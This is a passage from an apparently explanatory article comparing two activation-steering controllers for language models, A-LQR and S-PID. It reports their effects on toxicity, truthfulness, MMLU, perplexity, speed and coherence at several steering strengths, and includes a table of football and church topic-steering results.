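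| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.26 → 0.12 | 8.30 → 9.01 | 79.4 → 78.5 | 53.2 → 76.3 | 78.8 → 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.72 → 0.22 | 8.61 → 8.83 | 82.5 → 82.8 | 55.3 → 84.7 | 82.8 → 75.4 |

Toxicity steering barely affected MMLU, but it more than doubled perplexity in Qwen 2.5 3B. Truthfulness steering lowered MMLU scores by about seven points in the two largest models, even though they had the highest truthfulness scores. A-LQR also slowed Llama 3 8B from 47 tokens per second to 34, whereas adding an ordinary steering vector had no measurable effect on speed.

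Only some of these gains come from the Jacobians. The researchers built a second controller, S-PID, that uses the same targets and live measurements but no Jacobians. It cut toxic outputs in Qwen 2.5 32B to 0.28%, almost as low as A-LQR's 0.22%, at nearly the same perplexity. In Llama 3 8B, the truthfulness scores were 63.0 for S-PID and 63.6 for A-LQR, which is within the variation between runs. A-LQR clearly led on truthfulness in other models, including Gemma 2 2B, where it scored 67.8 to S-PID's 58.3. The Jacobians seem to help in some settings, while feedback and a suitable target account for much of the gain in all of them.

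### Larger doses

Skifstad and colleagues also compared the two controllers at several values of $\lambda$ on highly toxic prompts. S-PID reduced toxicity more than A-LQR at low values, but its output became incoherent in most models when $\lambda$ reached 2. A-LQR's output mostly stayed coherent up to $\lambda = 2.5$.

The same $\lambda$ doesn't produce the same effect in both controllers, so a fairer comparison uses settings that leave similar amounts of toxicity. Degraded text tends to repeat itself, so a lower share of distinct word pairs is one sign of it. In Llama 3 8B, S-PID reached 0.7% toxicity with 27% distinct pairs, and A-LQR reached 1.3% with 55%. A-LQR had no such advantage in Gemma 2 2B, where S-PID reached 0.4% with 58% distinct pairs and A-LQR reached 1.0% with 56%. The benefit of using Jacobians at high doses therefore depends on the model.

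A-LQR's effect also levels off. When the researchers steered stories towards football and churches at the same time, the share that mentioned each topic rose as follows.

| $\lambda$ | Football | Church |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 61% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 27% |
| 2.0 | 88% | 47% |
| 2.5 | 90% | 62% |

A percentage cannot exceed 100, so the flattening could occur even if the underlying scores rose linearly. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, have no such limit. Football's log-odds rise by 2.3, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 in successive steps, so the response to $\lambda$ slows on this scale too. Competition between the two topics may partly explain this, because church was still gaining when football had almost stopped.

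None of these curves shows where the Jacobian's prediction becomes inaccurate. A story can stop changing topic while its activations keep changing, and text can become incoherent while the activation still follows the linear prediction at the measured layer. Steering experiments already run the model at each dose, so researchers could save the later activations and compare their changes with $J\delta$ before any rescaling. With feedback, the comparison has to use the corrections the controller applied, because their sizes depend on the errors it measured.
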